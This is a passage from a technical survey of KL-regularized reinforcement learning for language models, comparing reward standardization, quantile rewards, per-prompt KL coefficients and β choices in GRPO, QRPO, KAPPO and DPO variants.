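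Dividing by σ gives the rewards on every prompt the same variance. In the Gaussian case, the optimum for the direct KL is then exactly 1/(2β²) nats from the reference on every prompt, which is the same as giving each prompt its own KL budget of that size.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, find the same term for correct-or-incorrect rewards. They extend the analysis of Bae and colleagues by standardizing the rewards with the reference policy's pass rate p, and obtain

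KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = 1/(2β²) + O(β⁻³)

For raw rewards, the leading term is p(1 − p)/(2β²), which depends on the pass rate p. The paper concludes that standardization equalizes, to leading order, how much the model can learn from each prompt it gets right only some of the time.

The leading term is accurate only if β is large. The next term is (1 − 2p)/(6β³√(p(1 − p))), which comes from the skew of the rewards. At p = 0.1 it is as large as the leading term when β is 0.89, and at p = 0.001 when β is about 10. The table gives the exact divergence in nats:

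| β | Leading term 1/(2β²) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 312.5 | 72.7 | 24.3 | 8.2 |

At β = 0.04, the divergence on the hardest of these prompts is almost nine times that on the easiest, and the leading term is far too large for all three. Measured in the direct KL's direction, the divergence at β = 0.04 has practically reached its upper limit of −log p on all three prompts, so standardizing the rewards can't move the policy any further. The calculation also keeps σ fixed at its reference value, whereas GRPO recomputes it as the policy changes.

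### A test on trained policies

These results all assume that training reaches the point where the expected update is zero. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption on Qwen3.5-9B. Each prompt asked the model to choose one of four options and reply with a single letter, so the researchers could read the whole policy directly from the model's output probabilities.

The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses in its group that chose a different option. The bonus for an option shrinks as the option becomes more common, so a stationary policy can mix options even without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained on 128 prompts for 500 steps and also tested the policy on 64 new prompts.

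When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its stationary policy has no closed form here, so it was computed numerically, with exact averages over all possible groups. The table compares the predicted and trained probabilities of the best option.

| Group size | Predicted, no division | Trained, no division | Predicted, with division | Trained, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
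| 8 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

With division, every option's probability was within 0.01 of its predicted value, and the policies on the new prompts were almost the same. At group size 4, division lowered the predicted probability by 0.19, about twenty times the prediction error. Division therefore changed the final policy by the amount the theory predicted.

The test is strong evidence for the method of finding stationary policies, at least when the policy has only four choices. It doesn't test the βσ(π) formula, because Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. The size of the shift also depended on their diversity bonus. An ordinary reward for each response, without a penalty, would have led to the best option whether or not it was divided by the standard deviation.

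### Negligible differences and a common unit

The main objection to standardization is that it gives negligible differences in reward the same weight as large ones. Suppose a reward model scores two equally good answers 3.00 and 3.01, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Under GRPO's penalty with β = 0.04, training without division raises the probability of the second answer to 0.56. Training with division, in large groups, raises it to 0.9996, and would raise it by the same amount if the scores were 3 and 13 because one answer was dangerous.

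Random noise in the scores does less harm than one might expect, because the noise is part of σ. Suppose the scorer is a language model whose score for the same answer varies by 0.1 each time. The true difference of 0.01 is then only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the second answer ends at about 0.84. An error that the reward model repeats every time it sees the same answer is not reduced in this way, because it affects the scores exactly as a real difference in quality would.

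Critics object that, with correctness rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Using measured success rates on 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, Bay and Yearick estimated that division raised the share of the gradient that comes from prompts with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. To avoid this bias, a variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

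Defenders can reply that the division lets one β mean the same thing on every prompt. It removes differences in scale that come only from how careful the annotators were, and it lets a developer switch to a reward model with a different scale without retuning β. But it also removes real differences in importance between prompts. Whether the division is worthwhile depends on how much of the variation in scale is meaningful, and the evidence on reward models suggests that a fair part of it isn't.

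The argument that division removes an arbitrary reward scale is much weaker for correctness rewards, where GRPO is most common, because the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is already 1 on every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation only makes the scale depend on the current success rate.

Standardization also leaves the shape of the reward distribution unchanged, so one extreme score can make the differences among the others very small. If eight responses score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000, the last gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get between −0.39 and −0.37. GRPO then treats the responses that scored 0 and 6 almost identically, whereas a reward based on ranks would keep them well apart.

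## Replacing rewards by ranks within a prompt

Ranking the eight responses that scored 0 to 6 and 1,000 would space them evenly, however extreme the top score. The quantile reward puts ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt whose reward is no higher than that of the response being scored:

q(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref(·|x)

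If the reference policy gave only those eight responses, each equally often, their quantile rewards would be 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. Replacing the score of 1,000 with 7 would not change these quantile rewards.

Each response has to be ranked only against other responses to the same prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) points out that a score of 5.0 may be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one, so ranking responses to different prompts together would be meaningless.

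### Why the quantile reward is uniform

Suppose the rewards on a prompt are continuous, so that no two responses tie. A reference response has a quantile reward of at most 0.3 if it is among the lowest-scoring 30% of reference responses, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds for any other percentage, so the quantile reward of a reference response is uniform on [0, 1]. This is true on every prompt, for any reward model and reference policy.

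A strictly increasing transformation of the raw rewards preserves their order, so it leaves the quantile rewards unchanged. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a closely related reward. Multiplying all rewards on a prompt by 10 therefore has no effect, and neither do nonlinear transformations that are strictly increasing. In an earlier example, three equally likely responses had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and squaring these raised the optimal probability of the best response from 0.67 to 0.94. With quantile rewards, the responses get 1/3, 2/3 and 1 both before and after squaring, so their optimal probabilities at β = 1 stay at 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45.

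### The same divergence on every prompt

The normalizer Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses. For a uniform reward this is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Z no longer depends on the prompt. Under the optimal policy, the quantile reward has density exp(u/β)/Z and mean

m = 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β

and the KL divergence from the reference is m/β − log Z. At β = 0.1, m is 0.90 and log Z is 7.70, so the divergence is 9.00 − 7.70 = 1.30 nats on every prompt. When β is small, it is approximately log(1/β) − 1. Standardizing correct-or-incorrect rewards equalized the divergence only when β was large, but for continuous rewards the quantile reward does so exactly at any β. One β then amounts to the same KL budget for each prompt.

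The effective KL coefficient in raw reward units depends on how closely packed the reference rewards are. For Gaussian rewards with spread σ_x, it is about 2.5βσ_x near the median and 18.5βσ_x two standard deviations above it. It is proportional to the reward spread, as with group standardization, but it also rises in the tail, where a gain in raw reward hardly changes the rank.

As a result, rare responses stay fairly rare. When β is small, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a top-ranked response by about 1/β, and no response gains more than that. With raw rewards, the earlier one-in-a-million response that exploited an error in the reward model became almost universal. With ranks, it becomes only about ten times as common at β = 0.1, or one response in 100,000. But the same limit applies to rare responses that really are excellent.

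If raw rewards on a prompt are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_x, the optimal policy for the rank reward at β = 0.1 raises the mean raw reward by 1.50σ_x. Under Mroueh's bound, no policy with the same KL divergence can raise it by more than 1.61σ_x, so using ranks loses little efficiency on any one prompt.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N reference responses, also depends only on ranks. For continuous rewards, the chance that all N responses have quantile rewards of at most u is u^N, so the winner's quantile reward has density N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

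KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

One N therefore gives the same divergence on every prompt, just as one β does for quantile rewards. The connection is exact if the reward is the logarithm of the quantile reward. The exponential tilt then multiplies each response's probability by u^(1/β), which is the best-of-N policy with N = 1/β + 1. The plain quantile reward gives nearly the same policy when β is small:

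| β | KL with quantile rewards | N = 1/β + 1 | KL of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 11 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 101 | 3.63 |
| 0.001 | 5.91 | 1,001 | 5.91 |

Researchers long treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats for N = 100 and keeps growing with N. They also show that when all rewards differ and no response has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula should therefore be accurate for long answers, since each one is very improbable, unless many of them have the same reward.

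### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

A known normalizer also makes a new training method possible. DPO compares two responses because Z(x) then cancels. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the exact Z to learn from single responses instead. Their method, QRPO, minimizes the squared error

[ q(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

averaged over training responses. The error is zero for every response if π is the optimal policy. Estimating Z from samples of the raw reward would be hopeless at small β. For Gaussian rewards with a spread of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt.

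Before training, QRPO samples between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scores them. The estimated quantile reward of a training response, which can come from any source, is the share of these scores that are no higher than its own. Training raises a response's probability if its quantile reward is above β log Z and lowers it otherwise. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 0.77, so only the top 23% of reference responses become more likely.

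Matrenok and colleagues say that quantile rewards make β comparable across domains, whatever the original reward scale. When they moved from chat to programming, reward differences became about ten times larger. For REBEL, a method that fits raw reward differences, they multiplied β by 100. One factor of 10 accounted for the new scale. The other was meant to keep the policy closer to the reference, because they expected training on fixed data to generalize less well. For QRPO, which uses quantile rewards, they needed only the second factor of 10, so the best β still depended on the task.

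The experiments compared QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that normalizes for length and has no reference model. The chat experiments covered every combination of two models, two datasets, six ways of choosing the training responses and nine settings of β and the learning rate. Nine more runs on LeetCode programming problems brought the total to 225 trained models per algorithm. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and the average share of tests passed for LeetCode, in percent.

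| Task | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO had or tied for the best result in all five rows, though some margins were small. Matrenok and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

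These numbers compare whole algorithms and don't isolate the effect of removing reward scale. DPO and SimPO train only on which response won, so they don't use the reward model's scale either. REBEL does use it, but trains on pairs of responses, while QRPO trains on single responses. A direct test would train the same algorithm on raw, standardized and quantile rewards.

The chat models also probably stopped far from the optimum. The best QRPO models used β between 0.0003 and 0.003 and came from less than half a pass through the data. At β = 0.0003, reaching the optimum would require the log-probability of a median response to fall by about 1,660 nats. We therefore can't assume that these models moved equally far on every prompt.

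### Calibrated rewards

Balashankar and colleagues use the same quantity, except that ties count as half, and call it the calibrated reward. They estimate it from 100 reference responses per prompt and then train with PPO.

The first check compared raw scores with ranks, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 100 responses to each of ten prompts. Ranks are evenly spaced, but on most prompts the raw scores were far from even, by an amount that differed between prompts. Using the same β with raw rewards would therefore have moved the policy by different amounts on these prompts.

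The experiments come closer to a direct test than QRPO's because they include PPO with the uncalibrated reward as a baseline. Calibrated rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best methods closely on summarization. The results were also similar to GRPO's, but did not require sampling several new responses to each prompt during training, as GRPO does.

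However, the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against the reference model, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Training on the calibrated reward maximizes this same win rate, subject to a KL penalty. The comparison therefore shows that calibration helps when only the order of responses matters, but it can't show whether the lost magnitudes were useful.

A developer can also apply a function to the calibrated reward. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with continuous rewards, any such function still gives the same divergence on every prompt. They use exponential functions to train a model for later use with best-of-N sampling. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) converts ranks within a group into the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution. If the ranks came from the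 reference policy and the penalty were the usual KL, the policy would move 1/(2β²) nats from the reference on every prompt, as with standardized Gaussian rewards.

### Ties and 0/1 rewards

With correct-or-incorrect rewards, most responses tie, and the result depends on how the quantile reward counts ties. Let p be the reference policy's success rate. If ties count fully, as in QRPO, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. If ties count as half, a correct answer gets 1 − p/2 and a wrong one (1 − p)/2, and the gap is always 0.5. At β = 0.1, this gives:

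| Success rate p | Gap, ties count fully | KL | Gap, ties count half | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Neither rule for counting ties gives every prompt the same KL divergence. Counting ties fully makes the effective coefficient β/p, where p is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt, so the penalty is strongest on prompts that the reference policy rarely solves. Counting ties as half reduces the reward gap on every prompt from 1 to 0.5, which has the same effect as doubling β.

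QRPO's rule gives a gap of 0.1 on both prompts A and B from the running example. This removes the fourfold difference in scale, but at β = 0.1 the better response reaches a probability of only 0.23.

Matrenok and colleagues derived but didn't test a version of QRPO for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values. It estimates the probability of each value and computes Z separately for each prompt. They treated their LeetCode reward, the share of tests passed, as continuous, but it can still have many ties, for example if many programs fail every test. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) adapts quantile rewards to the best score among k attempts and also describes their use with tied rewards as an approximation.

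### Few reference samples

With n reference responses, the standard error of an estimated quantile q is √(q(1 − q)/n). At the median, this is 0.5 for one response, 0.11 for 20 and 0.05 for 100. The loss divides these errors by β, so an error of 0.1 shifts the target log-probability by 1 nat at β = 0.1 and by 33 nats at β = 0.003.

When the quantile reward is estimated from a single reference response, it is 1 for any response that scores at least as high and 0 for the rest. If that reference response is better than 90% of the others, only the top 10% get a reward of 1, and the optimum for these estimated rewards at β = 0.1 is 2.30 nats from the reference policy. If it is worse than 90% of them, the optimum is 0.105 nats away. The exact quantile reward would give 1.30 nats in both cases. Rescaling the raw rewards still has no effect, but the divergence now varies by chance between prompts.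 The errors average out only if the network generalizes across similar prompts.

One or three reference responses nevertheless worked well in the chat experiments. Matrenok and colleagues found that extra samples hardly helped when the training responses came from a stronger model. Most of those responses outscore nearly all reference responses, so a few samples are enough to place them near the top. Extra samples did help when the training responses came from the reference model. The researchers acknowledge a related limitation when a model becomes much better than its reference, because nearly all its responses then have quantile rewards close to 1. They suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training.

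### Losing the size of the differences

Suppose one prompt asks how to relight a gas boiler, and the answers range from dangerous to careful. Another asks for the opposite of "hot", and the answers differ only in punctuation. Rewards are Gaussian on both prompts, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.02. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.30 nats on each prompt, and its answers outrank 90% of the reference policy's on average. The mean reward rises by 3.0 on the first prompt and by 0.03 on the second.

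With raw rewards and a single β, nearly all of the 2.61 nats would go to the boiler question, and the total gain would be 4.57 instead of 3.04. Treating the prompts equally therefore gives up a third of the possible gain if the rewards are accurate. It may also do harm on the second prompt, where the reward differences are so small that they could reflect a quirk of the reward model. The policy would then learn that quirk as thoroughly as it learns to avoid dangerous advice.

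A bounded reward can keep some information about how close two responses are, as IPO's does. Balashankar and colleagues note that their calibrated reward leads to the same objective as IPO. However, IPO averages the probability that annotators prefer one response to another, so a pair on which annotators are split contributes little. The calibrated reward counts every comparison between two different scores as a certain win or loss, however close the scores are.

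*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise for groups of sampled responses. Its normalization starts from ranks but partly preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards within a prompt, compressing extreme gaps so that one outlier can't dominate. It still doesn't distinguish the boiler question from the trivial one, because it is still meant to put advantages on a comparable scale. A simpler remedy would be to round the rewards before ranking them, so that negligible differences become ties. If every response to a prompt ties, the policy doesn't move on that prompt. But the developer must then decide how small a difference is negligible, which again requires a unit of reward that means the same on every prompt.

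## Setting the coefficient prompt by prompt

Standardization and ranking are meant to remove differences in scale between prompts. A developer can also set those differences on purpose, by giving each prompt its own KL coefficient or, equivalently, multiplying its rewards by a factor chosen for that prompt. This is easiest with correctness rewards. They already share a unit across prompts, so the coefficient can depend on something else, such as how hard the prompt is.

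### At least one success in k attempts

In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok and colleagues show that using the known training objective pass@k amounts to choosing the KL coefficient prompt by prompt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct. Training on it is meant to counter sharpening, in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

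If the success rate on a prompt is p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the objective on that prompt is

1 − (1 − p)^k − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a given p, the KL divergence is smallest when the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. Its derivative with respect to p is then L(p) − L(p_ref), where L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of success and p_ref is the reference policy's success rate. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives an equation for the optimal success rate p*:

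k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β [ L(p*) − L(p_ref) ]

The left side is the rate at which pass@k increases with the success rate, and the right side is the rate at which the penalty changes. For k of 2 or more, the left side falls from k to 0 as p* goes from 0 to 1, while the right side rises from minus infinity to infinity, so they cross exactly once, at a success rate above p_ref. The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly.

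Ordinary training with coefficient β′ satisfies the same equation with β′ in place of β and 1 on the left. The two optimal policies are therefore identical if β′ equals

β_eff(x) = β / [k(1 − p*(x))^(k−1)]

Keeping β and multiplying the rewards by β/β_eff(x) has the same result. The table compares the two objectives for k = 2 and β = 0.5.

| Reference success rate | Ordinary: success rate | Ordinary: KL | Pass@2: success rate p* | Pass@2: β_eff | Pass@2: KL |
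|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The total KL divergence is nearly the same for ordinary training (0.61 nats) and pass@2 training (0.63 nats), but the harder prompt's share rises from 46% to 81% under pass@2. Once a model usually solves a prompt, a second attempt rarely fails when the first does, so improving the success rate on that prompt adds little to pass@2.

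The penalty is weaker than in ordinary training if k(1 − p*)^(k−1) is above 1. This happens when the final success rate p* is below 0.5 for k = 2, or below about 0.37 for k = 4. Because these thresholds apply to the final success rate, whether a prompt counts as hard depends on β as well as on the reference model.

This method prioritizes hard prompts, but it doesn't offset reward scale. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 10 multiplies the left side of the equation by 10 and moves the policy further. The method also doesn't account for label quality. If a faulty checker accepts only a rare, wrong answer, the prompt looks hard, and the method pushes the policy more strongly toward that answer.

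### Rewards with partial credit

For rewards that can take many values, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected best reward among k responses. Matrenok and colleagues prove that its optimum is the usual exponential tilt with each reward r replaced by

S_x(r) = k ∫ F*(u)^(k−1) du, integrated over all u up to r

where F*(u) is the share of the optimal policy's responses with a reward of at most u. A response adds to the maximum only to the extent that it beats the best of the other k − 1 responses, and F*(u)^(k−1) is the chance that none of them scores above u. With 0/1 rewards, F* is constant at 1 − p* between 0 and 1, so the integral gives the single factor k(1 − p*)^(k−1).

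When the reward takes more than two values, F* varies between the lowest and highest reward, so a single factor can't rescale every gap correctly. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the optimal policy for k = 2 gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In ordinary training, both gaps between adjacent rewards are 0.5. Under max@2, the lower gap shrinks to 0.2 and the upper one stays at 0.5. The effective coefficient is therefore 2.5β for the lower gap and β for the upper one. Because max@2 transforms the rewards nonlinearly, it isn't equivalent to setting a separate β for each prompt.

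The difficulty interpretation also requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. Matrenok and colleagues assume that rewards have a common range, as when the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. Without a common range, a low average reward could mean that the prompt is hard or only that its scorer is strict.

Calculating S_x requires estimating the whole reward distribution on each prompt. The experiments avoid this by applying max@k to the quantile reward, which makes the transformation the same function of rank on every prompt. As with any function of the quantile reward, the KL divergence is then equal on all prompts without ties, so quantile-based max@k can't shift divergence from easy prompts to hard ones and only makes the top ranks within each prompt more valuable.

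### Results on mathematics and code

Matrenok and colleagues call their framework KAPPO. Before training, it samples 30 reference responses to each prompt, estimates the success rate or the reward distribution, and uses that estimate to compute the prompt's coefficient. This took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. They applied KAPPO to DPO, GRPO and A*PO. A*PO minimizes the same kind of squared error as QRPO and needs only one new response per prompt.

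For mathematics, they trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B on the MATH dataset and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a much harder competition held after both models' release. The A*PO model trained with k = 1 improved most over the starting model with one attempt per problem, and this advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k = 2 or 4 usually gained somewhat less with one attempt but overtook the k = 1 model with many attempts.

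The results for code were similar. Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and tested on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6. The model trained with k = 1 usually did best with one attempt, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts increased. Models trained with larger k kept more of their lead over the starting model. Because these runs used quantile rewards, the improvement is evidence for favoring top-ranked responses, not for giving hard prompts a smaller coefficient.

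They also compared KAPPO with PKPO, a method that optimizes pass@k directly and needs at least k new responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage of the hardest MATH validation problems that each model solved.

| Model and method | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, before training | 37.4 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 2 | 65.3 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| PKPO, k = 2 | 66.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 |
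| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 4 | 64.5 | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| PKPO, k = 4 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 23.9 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 2 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| PKPO, k = 2 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 4 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| PKPO, k = 4 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 89.2 |

When the number of attempts matched the k used in training, KAPPO and PKPO scored within half a percentage point of each other in all four comparisons. KAPPO generated 128,000 responses during training, while PKPO generated 256,000 with k = 2 and 512,000 with k = 4. This is good evidence that training can get the benefits of pass@k without groups of k responses. The evidence that adjusting k has the intended effect is weaker. On Qwen3-4B, KAPPO did slightly worse with k = 4 than with k = 2 at every number of attempts, including 16.

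The formula for the optimum probably doesn't fully explain the gains either. The A*PO runs on mathematics used β between 0.00025 and 0.001. At β = 0.0005 and k = 2, the optimal success rate is about 99.8% on both prompts in the worked example, and in ordinary training it is even closer to 100%. The reward factors are 0.0032 and 0.0045, so even the harder prompt gets a much stronger penalty than in ordinary training with the same β.

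If the reference model never solved a prompt in its 30 tries, KAPPO estimates the prompt's success rate as zero and sets the reward factor to k, the highest possible value. With k = 2, a correct answer is worth 2, whereas on a prompt with a single success in 30 it is worth 0.0047. A prompt with a true success rate of 1% has a 74% chance of producing no success in 30 tries, so chance decides whether many hard prompts get the highest factor. The A*PO runs did prioritize hard prompts, but much more abruptly than the worked example suggests.

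GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the factor if it were applied to the rewards. For 0/1 rewards, Matrenok and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the advantages by the factor after the division.

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, use a simpler rule based on the same idea. They multiply GRPO's β by a function that increases with the average accuracy of the current batch, reasoning that the reference model is more useful to stay close to when the model being trained is succeeding than when it is failing. All prompts in a batch share the resulting coefficient, so a hard prompt among easy ones still gets a strong penalty. The rule also gradually strengthens regularization as accuracy rises during training.

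Qwen3-8B solved 76.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 32 attempts when trained with Lin and colleagues' method and 63.3% when trained with GRPO, a difference of four problems out of 30. The average gain over six benchmarks was 2.7 points. But the method also samples prompts more often when their success rates are near 0.5, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient.

### The role of β in DPO

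Other methods vary the coefficient in DPO, which learns from comparisons. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, let

Δ = log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) )

This log-ratio gap measures how far training has shifted the log-odds toward y₁. If the annotator prefers y₁, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). If a share P of all annotators prefer y₁, the average loss on the pair is

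−P log σ(βΔ) − (1 − P) log σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − P), which is zero when σ(βΔ) = P. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, training therefore ends at

Δ = (1/β) log( P/(1 − P) )

The log-ratio gap equals the log-odds of the preference divided by β. If 73% of annotators prefer y₁, the log-odds are 1, so the gap is 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5.

The coefficient β in this formula both limits how far the policy moves and sets how DPO converts log-ratios into predicted choices. If the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 10, the predicted agreement is 73% when β is 0.1 and 95% when β is 0.3. Lowering β on one pair can therefore mean either that we accept more movement or that we trust the annotators less.

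The coefficient also affects how fast the model learns. The derivative of the loss on a labeled pair has size βσ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is 0. Kruzhilov confirmed that the first gradients in real runs were proportional to β within about 2% over a 20-fold range. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, Qwen3-4B hardly moved at β = 0.0005. It moved furthest at β = 0.002, to 0.83 nats per token, and reached only 0.54 nats at β = 0.01. So a very small coefficient can produce almost no movement, even though it should permit the most. The AdamW optimizer, which most developers use, partly offsets this by rescaling gradients. But it rescales each parameter's gradient for the whole batch, so a pair with a smaller β still has less influence than the others.

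This matters for the DPO version of KAPPO. In the worked example, β_eff is 0.96 on the easier prompt and 0.41 on the harder one, so a pair from the harder prompt initially has less than half the influence on training, even though the policy is meant to move further on that prompt. The problem is worse with the much smaller base coefficients used in the experiments. At a base β of 0.0002 and k = 2, prompts with at least one reference success get a coefficient between about 0.10 and 0.26, while prompts with none get 0.0001, which makes their initial gradients around a thousand times smaller.

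The exact equivalence with pass@k doesn't hold for these DPO runs either. Matrenok and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, so a correct answer always beat a wrong one. The DPO loss has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous. The wrong answer would have to win 27% of the comparisons to match a reward gap of 1.

Even so, for both models, DPO with k = 2 overtook standard DPO on AIME 2026 as the number of attempts increased. One possible reason is simply tighter regularization. Standard DPO used coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05, well below the 0.10 to 0.26 that the k = 2 version would have used on most prompts.

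### β-DPO

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) was an early attempt to adapt the coefficient to the data. It found that the best β depended on how different the two responses in a pair were. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the two responses are often similar, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. Replacing each rejected response with one from a small model made the two responses easier to tell apart, and a higher β then improved the results.

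For each pair i, they define M_i as β₀Δ_i, where β₀ is a base value such as 0.1. M_i is the reward gap that the current policy implies. The coefficient for the pair would be

β_i = β₀ [1 + α(M_i − M₀)]

where M₀ is a running average of M_i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The coefficient rises when the policy already separates the two responses widely. Wu and colleagues regard such pairs as uninformative and want cautious updates on them, and they lower β on close pairs to allow larger ones.

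Applied to each pair, this rule would partly offset reward scale. If annotators prefer the better response 62% of the time on one pair and 95% on another, the log-odds are about 0.5 and 3. With β set to 0.1 for both pairs, the log-ratio gaps at the optimum are 5 and 30. Under the rule, with α = 0.5 and M₀ fixed at 1, the gaps become about 6.2 and 20, which cuts the ratio between them from 6 to about 3.2. The rule has this effect whether the larger log-odds come from a real difference in quality or from more careful annotators.

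Adjusting β for each pair made training unstable, though. Wu and colleagues tested it on mixtures of the original data and the easy pairs. With 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 16.8% with per-pair coefficients, and 34.9% with M_i averaged over the batch. They therefore chose the batch version, which gives all pairs in a batch the same coefficient. In random batches of 64 pairs, the average varies only an eighth as much as the individual values, so averaging removes most of the variation between prompts.

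β-DPO also filters the data. It keeps 80% of each batch, favoring pairs whose M_i is close to the average, because a very large M_i suggests an uninformative pair and a very negative one suggests a wrong label. On the dialogue data, the full method raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for a 410-million-parameter model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, filtering alone reached 29.0% and adapting β alone only 27.2%. For the larger one, adapting β contributed more, with 55.2% against 53.4%. The filter responds to label quality more directly than the coefficient does.

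### ε-DPO

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do set a coefficient for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, asks whether a slightly different β would make the policy separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly. It considers two alternatives:

β⁻ = β/(1 + ε) and β⁺ = β/(1 − ε)

where ε is a small number. Training a new model for each would be far too expensive, so they approximate it by mixing the next-token scores of the current policy and the reference model. Weights of 1 + ε and −ε give the policy for β⁻, and weights of 1 − ε and ε give the one for β⁺. If the log-odds of the preferred response fall steadily as β goes from β⁻ through β to β⁺, the pair gets β⁻. If they rise steadily, it gets β⁺. Otherwise it keeps β. After each step, the average of the chosen values becomes the new β.

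For whole responses, this test depends only on the sign of Δ. At the optimum, dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies Δ by 1 + ε. If Δ is positive, a lower β increases the preferred response's advantage, so the pair gets β⁻. If Δ is negative, training has so far moved the policy toward the rejected response. A lower β would move it further that way, so the pair gets β⁺. The actual method mixes scores token by token, so it can depart from this rule.

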